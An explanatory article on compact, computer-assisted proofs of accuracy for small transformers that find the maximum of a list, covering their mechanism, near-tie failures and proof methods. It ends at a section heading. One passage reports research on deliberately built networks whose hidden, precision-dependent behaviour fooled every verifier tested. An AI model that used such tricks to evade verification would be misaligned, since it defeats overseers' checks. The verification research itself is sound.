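# Proving the accuracy of small transformers that find the maximum of a list

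## The Max-of-K task and the models trained on it

Max-of-K is a small test problem for neural networks. The input is a list of K whole numbers and the correct output is the largest, so for the list 40, 62, 3, 0 the answer is 62. One line of ordinary code solves the task perfectly. Researchers train networks on it because a network that has learned it from examples has few enough weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to study matrix by matrix. For short lists, a computer can also run the network on every possible input and count the mistakes.

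Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the task to ask whether understanding how a network works reduces the computation needed to prove how accurate it is. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find the maximum of a list. They then worked out from the weights what algorithm the models had learned (this kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability), and used what they found to write computer-assisted proofs that a model gives the correct answer for at least a stated share of all possible lists.

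Jason Gross, who had previously worked on verified encryption software, led the project and devised the proof strategies. Rajashree Agrawal contributed to a preliminary experiment on lists of two numbers, Thomas Kwa and Euan Ong extended it to longer lists, and Lawrence Chan led the writing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the work. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post that accompanied the paper, ARC called provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal but considered the project a useful starting point for alternatives. Gross and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

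### Why prove what testing already suggests

Testing works well on these models. Running a typical one on ten thousand random lists would give its accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point. In *40*, an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Gross why anyone would bother with proofs.

A random sample can miss a small group of inputs on which the model fails badly, whereas a proof has to account for every input. For lists of four numbers, an easy way to do that is to run the model on every possible list, which Gross said takes a minute or a minute and a half. But each number can take 64 values, so every number added to the list multiplies the count of inputs by 64. For lists of twenty, Gross and colleagues estimate that running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3. A proof for lists that long can't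 check the inputs one at a time.

Filan objected that someone worried about rare disasters would not care much about average accuracy. Gross replied that the proofs split the inputs into groups and bound each group separately, so one can give the dangerous groups more weight without changing the strategy, although the bounds might be much worse.

The other part of the answer, now the larger part, is understanding. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs about networks and became a way of grading explanations of them, because the proofs are so hard to get. Most tests of an explanation check whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, the slides for a seminar talk, Gross pointed out that a complete record of the network's arithmetic on every input is perfectly faithful but too long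 to explain anything.

Proof length can therefore serve as a measure of how well someone understands a network. If someone has established that the order of the numbers has almost no effect on a network's output, a proof can treat all orderings of a list as one case, with a small allowance for error. This makes it shorter than a proof that goes through the orderings separately. A short proof of a strong claim is evidence that its author has found real structure in the network. The measure is also hard to cheat on, which matters if automated systems are to produce the explanations. Gross gave the example of OpenAI's work in which one language model wrote labels for the neurons of another. It is difficult to say how far to trust such labels, whereas anyone can check a proof and see how long it is.

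Gross and colleagues chose a task as trivial as finding a maximum because formal verification takes so much work, not because their approach requires it. Engineers have verified very few large software projects, none of them comparable to a large transformer, and any verification project takes a lot of work before it produces a first result. So they chose the simplest setting in which they could test whether formal reasoning about a model's behaviour can beat brute force at all. The main experiments use lists of four numbers, the longest for which they could still run every input. They therefore know each model's exact accuracy and can compare it with the accuracy guaranteed by a proof that needs less computation.

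### Tokens, attention and a little matrix algebra

A transformer works on tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary. In a language model these are mostly words and pieces of words, while in Max-of-K they are the integers from 0 to 63. Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a row of 64 entries with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The vector for 62 is no closer to the vector for 61 than to the vector for 3, so the model has to learn the order of the numbers from training examples.

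The embedding turns each token into a shorter vector. It is a table of weights with one row per token. A second table, the positional embedding, has one row per position in the list, and the model adds each token's row to the row for its position. The maximum of a list does not depend on order, so a perfect solution would not need the positional embedding. The architecture includes it anyway, so any proof has to account for whatever small effect it has.

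Attention moves information from one place in the list to another. The model computes a score for each place, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those places. It converts the scores with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 give about 1, 2.7 and 20.1, which become weights of roughly 4%, 11% and 84%. Two properties of softmax matter for the proofs. A place with a modest lead in score gets most of the weight, and only the differences between scores count, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the weights.

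The model outputs one score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the token with the highest logit is its answer. In Gross's slides, a model given the list 40, 62, 3, 0 produces a logit of 32.6 for 62, 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63. The proofs use the logit difference, which is a wrong token's logit minus the correct token's. For 61 in this example, it is 16.8 − 32.6 = −15.8. The model is right about a list exactly when the logit difference is negative for all 63 wrong tokens.

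The proofs that need less computation repeatedly use two ideas from linear algebra, rank and the singular value decomposition. A matrix has rank one if it is the product of a single column and a single row, so all its rows are multiples of that row. A 64 × 64 matrix contains 4,096 numbers, but 128 are enough to specify it if it has rank one. In general, the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as such a sum, ordered from the largest piece to the smallest, and the singular values are the sizes of the pieces. If the first singular value is far larger than the second, the first piece alone is a good approximation of the whole matrix, and reasoning about it takes much less computation.

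### The forward pass, line by line

The forward pass is the calculation that turns a list into the model's answer. It depends on the list length K, the vocabulary size v and the width d of the model's internal vectors. In the main experiments, K = 4, v = 64 and d = 32. The 4 × 64 matrix **x** represents the list in one-hot form, with one row per number.

**Embed.** The model looks up each token's row in the embedding E (64 × 32) and adds the positional embedding P (4 × 32):

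h₀ = **x**E + P

The result is a 4 × 32 matrix, with one vector of width 32 for each place in the list.

**Score attention.** Two 32 × 32 matrices, the query matrix Q and the key matrix K, determine the scores. (The paper uses the letter K both for this matrix and for the list length. Inside a matrix product it always means the key matrix.)

α = h₀QKᵀh₀ᵀ / √d

The superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped. The result is a 4 × 4 table of the scores that each position assigns to itself and the others. A transformer of this kind normally lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. This restriction makes no difference here because the answer comes from the last position, which can attend to all the others, so only the last row of the table matters. The token in the last position is called the query token. In the list 40, 62, 3, 0, it is 0.

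**Average, and add the direct contribution.** Softmax turns the scores into weights. The model averages the vectors in h₀ with those weights, passes the result through the value matrix V and the output matrix O (both 32 × 32), and adds back the vectors it started from:

h₁ = softmax(α)h₀VO + h₀

The final "+ h₀" gives the query token a route to the output that bypasses attention, known as the direct path. Its contribution depends only on the last number. That number narrows the possible answers, since a last number of 50 rules out every answer below 50, but it gives no information about the other three numbers.

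**Unembed.** The unembedding U (32 × 64) converts the last row of h₁ into 64 logits:

ℓ = (last row of h₁)U

Putting the steps together, and writing aᵢ for the attention weight on place i and hᵢ for row i of h₀, the whole model is

ℓ = a₁h₁VOU + a₂h₂VOU + a₃h₃VOU + a₄h₄VOU + h₄U

where h₁ to h₄ now stand for the four rows of h₀. Each place contributes a row of 64 numbers, attention decides how much each contribution counts, and the direct path adds one more row. For 40, 62, 3, 0 the model gets the right answer by putting nearly all the weight on the second place and turning the vector it finds there into a high logit for 62.

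The design comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which studied small transformers of this type as a first step towards reverse-engineering large ones. It is attractive for proofs because softmax is its only non-linear step before the final choice of the largest logit. Elhage and colleagues observed that when the attention weights are held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so their contributions add up.

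The models have one layer and one attention head (a single set of the matrices Q, K, V and O), and they lack several parts of an ordinary transformer. Elhage and colleagues regarded two of the omissions as superficial. Biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its output, can be folded into the other weights, and so can most of layer normalisation, which rescales the internal vectors. The more important omission is the MLP layers, the blocks of conventional neurons that normally follow each attention layer. Leaving them out removes one of the main difficulties of proving things about real transformers. Elhage and colleagues called their own lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness. These layers are still difficult to handle in proofs, and Gross told Filan that the non-linear parts of networks seem to be the hardest to compress.

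### Training and accuracy

Each model's seven matrices contain 8,320 weights in total. Gross and colleagues generated 384,000 random lists for each model, drawing every number uniformly from 0 to 63, and trained the model for 3,000 steps, using 128 lists per step. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, so the training data cover less than 2.5% of them. A model that had only memorised its examples would fail on nearly all the other lists. Training one model took less than an hour on a single ordinary processor.

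They repeated the procedure from 151 random starting points (seeds). They closely studied one of the resulting models, which they call the mainline model, and used the others to check that its mechanism and the proofs built on it were not specific to one training run.

Over all 16,777,216 lists, the models have a mean accuracy of 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 between models. An average model therefore gets about 13,000 lists wrong. The standard deviation is larger than the average error rate of 0.0008, so a minority of models make many more mistakes than the rest. The training lists are random, and in fifteen out of sixteen random lists the largest number is 32 or more. A model therefore trains on few lists with a small maximum, and loses little accuracy by getting them wrong.

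To test whether the proof strategies work on larger problems, Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, 151 for each of four further settings. They could not run every possible input through these models, so they estimated the accuracies by importance sampling, a form of random testing that draws some kinds of input more often than others and then corrects for it.

| List length K | Vocabulary size v | Possible lists | Mean accuracy ± standard deviation |
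|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2²⁴ | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 (exact) |
| 5 | 64 | 2³⁰ | 0.9990 ± 0.0018 |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁶⁰ | 0.9988 ± 0.0013 |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁷⁰ | 0.9972 ± 0.0031 |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹²⁰ | 0.995 ± 0.015 |

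## How the trained models find the maximum

The trained models give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. To work out this algorithm from the weights, Gross and colleagues first rewrote the model's arithmetic as a sum of terms, one for each path from input to output, without changing its outputs. They then looked for patterns in the resulting matrices.

### Splitting the output into paths

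A model's weight matrices are hard to interpret one at a time because the 32 coordinates of the internal vectors have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating those vectors, together with every matrix that acts on them, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. A single entry of E or Q therefore means little on its own. They addressed this by multiplying the matrices together along each route through the network, until both ends of the product correspond to tokens.

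For Max-of-K, write t₁ to t₄ for the four numbers in the list and q for the query token, which is the same as t₄. Write E[t] for the row of the embedding that belongs to token t, and Pᵢ for the positional vector of place i. The internal vector at place i is then E[tᵢ] + Pᵢ, and the logits are

ℓ = Σᵢ aᵢ (E[tᵢ] + Pᵢ)VOU + (E[q] + P₄)U

The attention weights aᵢ come from applying softmax to the scores

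sᵢ = (E[q] + P₄)QKᵀ(E[tᵢ] + Pᵢ)ᵀ / √d

The formula for the scores is the QK circuit, which determines how much attention each position receives. The part of the logits that passes through V and O is the OV circuit, which determines what a position adds to the output if the model attends to it. The last term, (E[q] + P₄)U, is the direct path.

Q and K appear only in the attention scores, and V and O appear only in what the model adds to the output. Once a position's attention weight is fixed, its effect on the logits doesn't depend on the query token. One can therefore study how the model assigns attention separately from how the attended tokens affect the logits, using a different table for each.

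### The five matrices

Both circuits still mix tokens with positions. Gross and colleagues separated them by taking the average of the four positional vectors, P̄, and adding it to every row of the embedding. Call the result Ē, and write P̂ᵢ = Pᵢ − P̄ for what is left of each positional vector. Since Ē[t] + P̂ᵢ equals E[t] + Pᵢ, nothing has changed. The query token always stands in the last place, so on the query side they added that place's own vector, P₄, to every row of E, which gives a matrix E_q. Multiplying everything out leaves five matrices:

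| Matrix | Formula | Size | Row | Column | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | E_q QKᵀĒᵀ | 64 × 64 | query token | attended token | score due to the token |
| EQKP | E_q QKᵀP̂ᵀ | 64 × 4 | query token | position | score due to the position |
| EVOU | ĒVOU | 64 × 64 | attended token | possible answer | logit due to the token |
| PVOU | P̂VOU | 4 × 64 | position | possible answer | logit due to the position |
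| EU | E_q U | 64 × 64 | query token | possible answer | logit from the direct path |

With these, the whole model fits on two lines:

sᵢ = (EQKE[q, tᵢ] + EQKP[q, i]) / √d

ℓ = Σᵢ aᵢ (EVOU[tᵢ] + PVOU[i]) + EU[q]

Moving the average position vector into the token matrices lets a proof give tighter bounds. This vector adds the same row of logits whichever position the model attends to, because the attention weights always sum to 1. If that row stayed in PVOU, a proof that bounds the token part and the position part separately could use a different wrong answer for each, and so add two worst cases that no list can produce together. With the row in EVOU, the proof accounts for it exactly, and PVOU holds only the small differences between positions.

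The five matrices have 12,800 entries in total, more than the model's 8,320 weights. Multiplying out therefore doesn't compress the model, but it does give entries that have a meaning. The matrices are also a manageable size here, whereas Elhage and colleagues noted that one OV matrix for a language model with 50,000 tokens has about 2.5 billion entries. Any compression has to come from patterns in the matrices, and those patterns are strong in these models.

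### Attending to larger numbers

In a heat map of EQKE for the mainline model, the colour changes steadily from left to right, as the attended token gets larger, and hardly at all from top to bottom, as the query token changes. Gross and colleagues tested this impression on all 151 models with a singular value decomposition. The first singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13. EQKE therefore very nearly has rank one, with a column entry for each query token and a row entry for each attended token. (Later proofs use this to save computation.)

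The column is almost constant. Singular vectors have length 1, so if all 64 entries were equal, each would be 1/8, or 0.125. The measured value is 0.1243, with a spread of 0.0003 between models. The query token therefore has almost no influence on which tokens the model attends to most. The entries of the row increase with the size of the attended token, nearly linearly in the mainline model.

If r(t) is the row's entry for token t, that token's score is about 7,800 × 0.124 × r(t) / √32, or 171 times r(t). The score rises by an average of 1.236 when the token goes up by 1. Since e^1.236 is about 3.44, 63 gets about 3.44 times as much attention as 62, nearly 12 times as much as 61 and about 41 times as much as 60. The second singular component, of size 13, would change a typical score by only about 0.04 if spread evenly over the matrix, or 3% of that average rise.

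The heat map has faint light and dark bands running across it, which means that the model separates large from small numbers a little better for some query tokens than for others.

Position matters much less than size. After division by √d, the entries of EQKP average 0.31, a quarter of the step between neighbouring tokens. When Gross and colleagues set the whole matrix to zero in every model, the average accuracy was 0.9993, compared with 0.9992 for the intact models. The models therefore lose no average accuracy when attention ignores the order of the list, though position could still change the outcome in a few close cases.

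### Copying what the model attends to

Row t of EVOU contains the 64 logits that the model would add if it gave all its attention to token t. If the model copies the token it attends to, the largest number in that row should be in column t, on the diagonal.

Elhage and colleagues had considered the same check and several others for language models, but did not think any of them fully captured copying. For example, a head that makes singular pronouns more likely in response to a singular noun is copying something, though not the word itself. This ambiguity does not arise in Max-of-K. If the model attends only to the max token, and that token's row of EVOU has its largest entry on the diagonal, the answer is right unless PVOU or the direct path changes it.

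The rows peak on the diagonal for every token above about 6.6, the average cut-off over the 151 models (standard deviation 1.2). The other entries are on average 21.7 below the diagonal entry in their row. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by *e*, so this margin is very large when attention is on the maximum.

In the list 40, 62, 3, 0 from Gross's slides, 62 is 22 steps above the next largest number, 40, so at 1.236 per step it gets hundreds of billions of times as much attention. The logits are therefore practically row 62 of EVOU plus a small contribution from the direct path. The average margin is 21.7, but margins vary considerably between wrong answers: the logit for 61 is 15.8 below the logit for 62, and the logit for 63 is 32 below it.

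The smallest tokens are the main exception to copying. In the mainline model, the rows for 0 to 5 do not reliably peak on the diagonal. This affects the answer only when the maximum is that small, since otherwise the model attends to a larger token. If copying fails for the seven tokens from 0 to 6, only the 7⁴ = 2,401 lists made up entirely of these tokens are at risk, or 0.014% of all lists. A training run contains only about 55 such lists.

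These lists are too few to account for an average of 13,000 mistakes per model, so most of the mistakes, at least in the less accurate models, must have other causes.

The last two of the five matrices are PVOU and EU, the direct path. PVOU is so small that a number's position has almost no effect on what the model copies. EU matters slightly more, with entries that average about 2.5 in size. It mostly favors large answers, almost regardless of the query token. This bias is sensible, because 63 is the maximum of 6.1% of random lists and 31 is the maximum of only 0.7%. EU also slightly favors the query token itself, which is the right answer in about 26% of lists.

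### Near-ties and repeated runners-up

A ratio of 3.44 between neighbouring tokens is large, but several copies of the second-largest number can get more attention in total than the largest. If a model has exactly the average values given above, and we ignore positions and the direct path, the three 62s in the list 62, 62, 62, 63 have a combined weight of 3 for every 3.44 on the 63. The 63 therefore gets 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention.

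Attention to the 63 pushes the logit for 62 below the logit for 63 by 21.7, and attention to a 62 does the reverse. The logit difference for the wrong answer 62 is therefore

−21.7 × 0.53 + 21.7 × 0.47 ≈ −1.5

The model is right, but by 1.5 logits instead of 21.7. The same calculation for other numbers of copies gives:

| List | Attention on 63 | Logit of 62 minus logit of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| one 62, one 63 | 77% | −11.9 |
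| two 62s, one 63 | 63% | −5.7 |
| three 62s, one 63 | 53% | −1.5 |
| four 62s, one 63 | 46% | +1.6 |

(Any other numbers in the list are small enough to ignore.) With four 62s, which requires a list of five numbers, the model incorrectly outputs 62.

These figures are illustrative, and a real model could easily fail with three copies. Gross and colleagues found that when all the attention is on the max token, the mainline model's highest-scoring wrong answer is typically at least 7 logits behind, so margins could be much smaller than 21.7. If 62 were only 7 logits behind in the row for 63, and the row for 62 kept its margin of 21.7, the model would get the list 62, 62, 62, 63 wrong by more than 6 logits.

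The parts of the model that make no difference to average accuracy can also change the answer when the case is this close. If the 63 were in a position with a positional score 0.31 lower than the others', its advantage over a single 62 would fall from 3.44 to about 2.5, and three 62s would outweigh it. The direct path can move the logits by more than the margin of 1.5. In the list 63, 62, 62, 62, the query token is a 62, so the direct path's slight preference for the query token favours the wrong answer.

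Near-ties are common. The second-largest value is exactly one below the largest in about a million lists of four, or 6.1% of all such lists. In most of these near-ties, the runner-up appears only once and the model picks the maximum by a wide margin. But failures on only about 1% of all near-ties would account for the errors that small tokens don't explain. Only 252 lists are of the most extreme kind, with three copies of a runner-up one below the maximum, so a test on 10,000 random lists would probably include none of them.

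### Longer lists

A longer list can contain more copies of a smaller number. At the same slope, a single max token outweighs up to three copies of the number one below it, eleven of the number two below, and forty of the number three below. In a list of twenty, a single 63 therefore outweighs nineteen copies of 60 but not nineteen copies of 61.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if a model's scores stay within a fixed range, the attention weight on every item goes to zero as the list grows. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by at most δ, the highest-scoring of n items gets a weight of at most e^δ / n, because each other item adds at least e^−δ times as much as it does to the sum that softmax divides by. This applies to any transformer with a fixed vocabulary, however well trained, because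 its scores have a fixed range. The researchers also trained a network with one attention head to find the maximum of sets of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but spread towards an even distribution as they kept doubling the number of items.

The general bound is very loose for the Max-of-4 models. Their scores span about 63 × 1.236 ≈ 78, and e^78 has 34 digits, so the bound does not rule out any list that one could write down. Problems start at five items because the competing numbers are right next to the maximum, not spread over the whole range.

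The problem is hardly noticeable on random lists. A very long random list contains about as many 63s as 62s, and the 63s together receive about 71% of the attention however long the list gets. This is consistent with the high average accuracy of the models that Gross and colleagues trained for lists of ten and twenty numbers. Those models may also have slopes steeper than 1.236, because each was trained on lists of the length it handles. A steeper slope widens the range of scores, which Veličković and colleagues showed requires larger weights or larger internal vectors.

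*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives evidence that the weakness can lie in the softmax rather than in what the network has learned about size. One network in the paper compared items by priority and learned from sets of at most 16 items, using a soft count that let every item contribute a little. Its accuracy fell to 42% on sets of 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand kept the same weights but counted only the best-scoring candidates, accuracy was at least 99.96% at every set size.

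This kind of repair works only if the correct item has the highest score, and Veličković and colleagues warn that in an ordinary trained transformer it may not. Mohsenvand found such a failure in other softmax networks, whose scores were off by a few thousandths of the priority range. The error made no difference among 16 items, but among thousands the top items were close enough together for it to change the answer. In Max-of-K, different numbers are at least 1 apart, and the models' scores for neighbouring numbers differ on average by four times the typical effect of position. A Max-of-4 model that gave all its attention to the highest score would therefore usually pick the 63, whether the list held one 62 or three.

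## What counts as an accuracy proof, and the brute-force version

The account of the mechanism so far rests on averages, heat maps and a few worked lists. It makes high accuracy likely but doesn't guarantee any particular figure. Gross and colleagues set out to prove such figures, one trained model at a time, and all their theorems have the same form:

E[ f(**t**, M(**t**)) ] ≥ b, for **t** drawn from D

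M is the model, **t** is an input list and D is the distribution the lists come from. The function f scores the model's output on a list, E is the average of the scores over D, and b is the number the proof establishes. In the Max-of-K proofs, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D gives all 64⁴ lists the same probability. The left-hand side is then the share of lists the model answers correctly, and b is an accuracy bound. If b is 0.9, the model gets at least 15,099,495 of the 16,777,216 lists right.

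An accuracy proof concerns one fixed set of weights. Statistical learning theory also proves bounds on accuracy, but most of them describe what a training procedure tends to produce. The same kind of theorem could cover other scores, such as log-loss, which penalises a model for being unsure of the right answer. A proof about log-loss would need the size of the logit differences as well as their sign, and the brute-force and cubic programs already compute both. Swapping minimums and maximums in most of the arguments would also give upper bounds on accuracy.

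### Which inputs the bound covers

Uniformly random lists are a natural choice for this task, but users may send something else. Reweighting the groups of inputs, as described earlier, adapts a proof to another D, but the bound can fall sharply. Suppose a model fails on all 2,401 lists made up of numbers from 0 to 6. These failures lower its accuracy by 0.014 percentage points when inputs are uniform. For a user who sends only such lists, its accuracy is zero, and so is any valid bound. Gross and colleagues add that a bound may also be poor because the proof devotes too little computation to the lists that are likely under the new D.

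Most research on verifying neural networks aims at something narrower than a bound over all inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the example of a classifier of handwritten digits, where a tool has to prove that no image within a small distance of a given image changes the answer. Researchers have recently applied such local certificates to interpretability. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified that a chosen subset of a vision model's components gives nearly the same output as the whole model throughout small regions around selected inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, did something similar for attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, although their results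 for deeper layers depend on an error estimate from samples. They perturbed the vectors that represent a sentence, typically by 3–7% of the distance to the nearest substitution of a real token, so the certified region would not normally contain any other sentence. A certificate of this kind for the list 40, 62, 3, 0 would not cover 40, 61, 3, 0. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, proved for a one-layer transformer that, given one fixed text and a fixed last token, the output stays the same whatever other tokens (up to a set number) come between them. This result falls between a local certificate and the Max-of-K bounds, which cover every list.

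### A program and an argument

Each proof combines a program, C, with a mathematical argument, Q. The program takes a model's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that for any model M′ with this architecture,

C(M′) ≤ the accuracy of M′

Running C on the trained model M gives b = C(M), and Q guarantees that b is no higher than M's true accuracy. The complete proof consists of Q and a record of every step that C took on M's weights.

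Q has to hold for all possible weights, so it can't rely on the model attending to large numbers or copying them. The researchers instead used what they knew about the mechanism to decide what C should compute. Running a program designed for these models on an untrained network would give a low bound, perhaps 0, which would be true but useless. A mistaken interpretation can therefore weaken a bound but can't make it false. The same Q also works for all 151 models, and only C has to be run again for each.

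Q is ordinary mathematics, written as lemmas and theorems for people to read, and C is ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Gross told Filan that one could put both into a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, but that the arguments were still on pen and paper. A sceptic would have to check the mathematics by eye, and then check that the code computes what the mathematics describes.

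There is also a gap between the mathematics and the machine. Q is about real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The models use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. In this arithmetic 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, and to 1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. Rounding of this kind affects both the run of C and the model itself. To close the gap, one would have to prove that the computed value of C is within some small ε of the exact value, and that the accuracy of the floating-point model is within some ε′ of the accuracy of its real-number counterpart. The guarantee for the model that actually runs would then be

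accuracy ≥ b − ε − ε′

Gross and colleagues expected existing methods to be good enough for this and left it to future work.

For the Max-of-K models the correction is probably tiny, since rounding can change an answer only if the two highest logits are almost equal. Rounding can matter much more in other networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a correct bound on the real-number version of a network need not hold for the network as deployed. The paper also presents networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier tested gave wrong results on them. Such networks have to be designed deliberately, and the Max-of-K models were not. But rounding also causes problems when nobody intends to deceive. In earlier years, the verification competition's rules allowed a small tolerance for rounding,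 so two tools could in principle give contradictory answers and both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026, but they concede that for cases extremely close to the boundary the verdict still depends on which software runs the network.

### How to measure the length of a proof

Q takes up some pages of mathematics, and its length doesn't depend on the size of the model. For any model of interest, a printout of the weights alone would be much longer. Gross and colleagues therefore ignore the length of Q and define the length of the proof as the length of C's computation. They report it both as a growth rate in terms of v, d and K and as an average number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) over the trained models.

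To count the operations, they ran their code on placeholder arrays that keep track of their shapes, and added up how many each step would take. For example, multiplying an m × n matrix by an n × p matrix takes about mnp multiplications and as many additions.

They made an exception for the singular value decomposition, counting only the work of checking the answer and not the work of finding it. Checking means confirming that the singular vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the pieces multiply out to the original matrix. The months that people spend studying a network don't count either. Gross told Filan that compact proofs are quick to check but not necessarily easy to find.

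Proof length can be a misleading measure in some formal systems, such as Martin-Löf type theory, where a short proof can require a long calculation to check. Gross and colleagues therefore either admit only systems in which checking time is proportional to proof length, or count the checker's steps instead.

Gross also stressed to Filan that a compact proof compresses the computation over all the inputs, not the network. For example, the five matrices EQKE, EQKP, EVOU, PVOU and EU contain more numbers than the weights do, but a program that computes them once can then look up entries instead of rerunning the whole model for each list.

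*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) keeps this definition and also measures a proof by the FLOPs needed to verify its bound. It tries to build such proofs from features that a second network has learned to extract from a model. It says the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models is that each proof must be written by hand.

### Assuming the worst about unexplained parts

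A proof that takes less computation than running every input can't track everything the model does. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that part of a network is unimportant. They usually test this by ablation, which means replacing the part's output with something uninformative and checking whether the network still works. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, mean ablation with the part's average output over many inputs, and resampling ablation with its output on another, randomly chosen input. Hadad and colleagues review the weaknesses of these choices. A zero may be a value that never occurred in training, while averages and samples reflect only the inputs that were drawn.

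Ablation also doesn't give a lower bound on accuracy. Setting EQKP to zero slightly raised the models' average accuracy, so an ablated model can be more accurate than the original.

In a proof, C has to pessimize, which means replacing the unexplained part with the value that is worst for the model's accuracy. If the answer is still right, it is also right with the true value. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "sound computation of worst-case error".

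PVOU, the effect of position on the output, shows how this works. Suppose the right answer is 63 and the wrong answer under consideration is 62. Suppose also that attending to the first place in the list adds 0.3 to the logit difference, and that attending to any of the other three subtracts 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) The true effect is the average of the four values, weighted by attention, so it varies from list to list. The four methods would replace it as follows:

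| Method | Replacement for the position effect |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | about 0, if the four places get equal attention on average |
| Resampling ablation | the value from another list, anywhere from −0.1 to +0.3 |
| Pessimizing | +0.3 |

If everything else in the model adds up to a logit difference of −1.5, the pessimized total is −1.2. The position effect then can't stop the model from preferring 63 to 62, however the model divides its attention among the places, and C has established this by picking the largest of four numbers. If everything else adds up to only −0.2, the pessimized total is +0.1 and C has to treat the answer as wrong, even though the real model might well get it right, for instance by attending mostly to the third place. Every pessimization reduces the computation but risks counting as wrong some lists that the model gets right.

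The bound depends heavily on which parts of the network C replaces with their worst case. If C allowed the attention weights to take any values, the worst case would be a model that puts no attention on the max token, and the bound would be 0%. Someone has to understand the network well enough to use the worst case only where it lowers the bound slightly.

Finding the worst case can take a lot of computation. If C had to search through all the lists for it, the proof would be no shorter than brute force. Gross and colleagues avoid this search by using relaxations, which replace the real inputs with a larger or simpler set of cases whose worst member is at least as bad as any real input. The +0.3 above comes from a relaxation that assumes the first place gets all the attention. This never quite happens, because softmax gives every place some weight, but the case is easy to evaluate and no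 real list can be worse.

Ordinary optimisation software would search for the worst case each time it runs. Here the researchers did most of that work by hand, in Q. They proved that, for all possible weights, the worst relaxed case in a group of lists is one of a few candidates, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged. C then only has to evaluate those candidates with the model's weights. It counts every list in the group as correct if the model passes on all the candidates, and counts none of the lists otherwise.

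### From the empty proof to brute force

The shortest possible proof uses a program that returns 0 without reading the weights. Q then needs only the fact that a share of lists can't be negative. This proof takes almost no computation, but it shows only that the model's accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of every model.

Brute force is the other extreme. C runs the model on every list, compares each answer with the true maximum, counts the correct answers and divides by the number of lists. Q is again trivial, because C's output is the accuracy by definition. No other method can give a better bound, so Gross and colleagues measure the tightness of every bound b by dividing it by this exact accuracy. Brute force therefore scores 1 and the empty proof 0. The rounding problem is also less serious, since C runs the floating-point model itself, though strictly the result holds only for hardware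 and software that do the arithmetic the same way.

Some easy proofs between these extremes require no understanding of the model. C can run the model on half of the lists and treat the rest as wrong. If the model gets all the lists in that half right, this proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the computation. The lists can be ones the model is known to answer correctly, because the work of finding them doesn't count. The bound then rises in proportion to the computation until it reaches the true accuracy. Gross described this straight line to Filan as the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding of the model. A thousandth of the brute-force computation gives a bound of 0.1% this way, so a proof of that length with a bound of 50% or 90% must use some regularity in the model.

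Brute force takes O(v^(K+1)·K·d) operations. There are v^K lists, and running the model on one of them takes O(v·K·d) operations, because the model turns K one-hot vectors of length v into vectors of width d, and vectors of width d back into logits for v tokens. The number of operations in the other steps grows no faster as long as d and K are smaller than v.

For K = 4, v = 64 and d = 32, running the model on a single list takes about 67,600 operations. The embedding takes 16,384, the matrices Q, K, V and O together take 32,768, the attention scores and averages take about 2,000, and the unembedding takes another 16,384 if the model computes logits for all four positions. Running the model on every list takes about 1.1 trillion operations, or roughly 2⁴⁰, which agrees with the estimate that Gross and colleagues give.

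For lists of twenty, the same count gives about 2¹³⁹. This is lower than the paper's estimate of 2¹⁴⁸, but still more than 2⁶⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Brute force takes this much computation because it uses no knowledge of the model. It runs the lists [40, 62, 3, 0] and [41, 62, 3, 0] as two unrelated cases, although the model gives almost no attention to 40 or 41 when the list contains 62.

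## The cubic proof: checking triples of tokens

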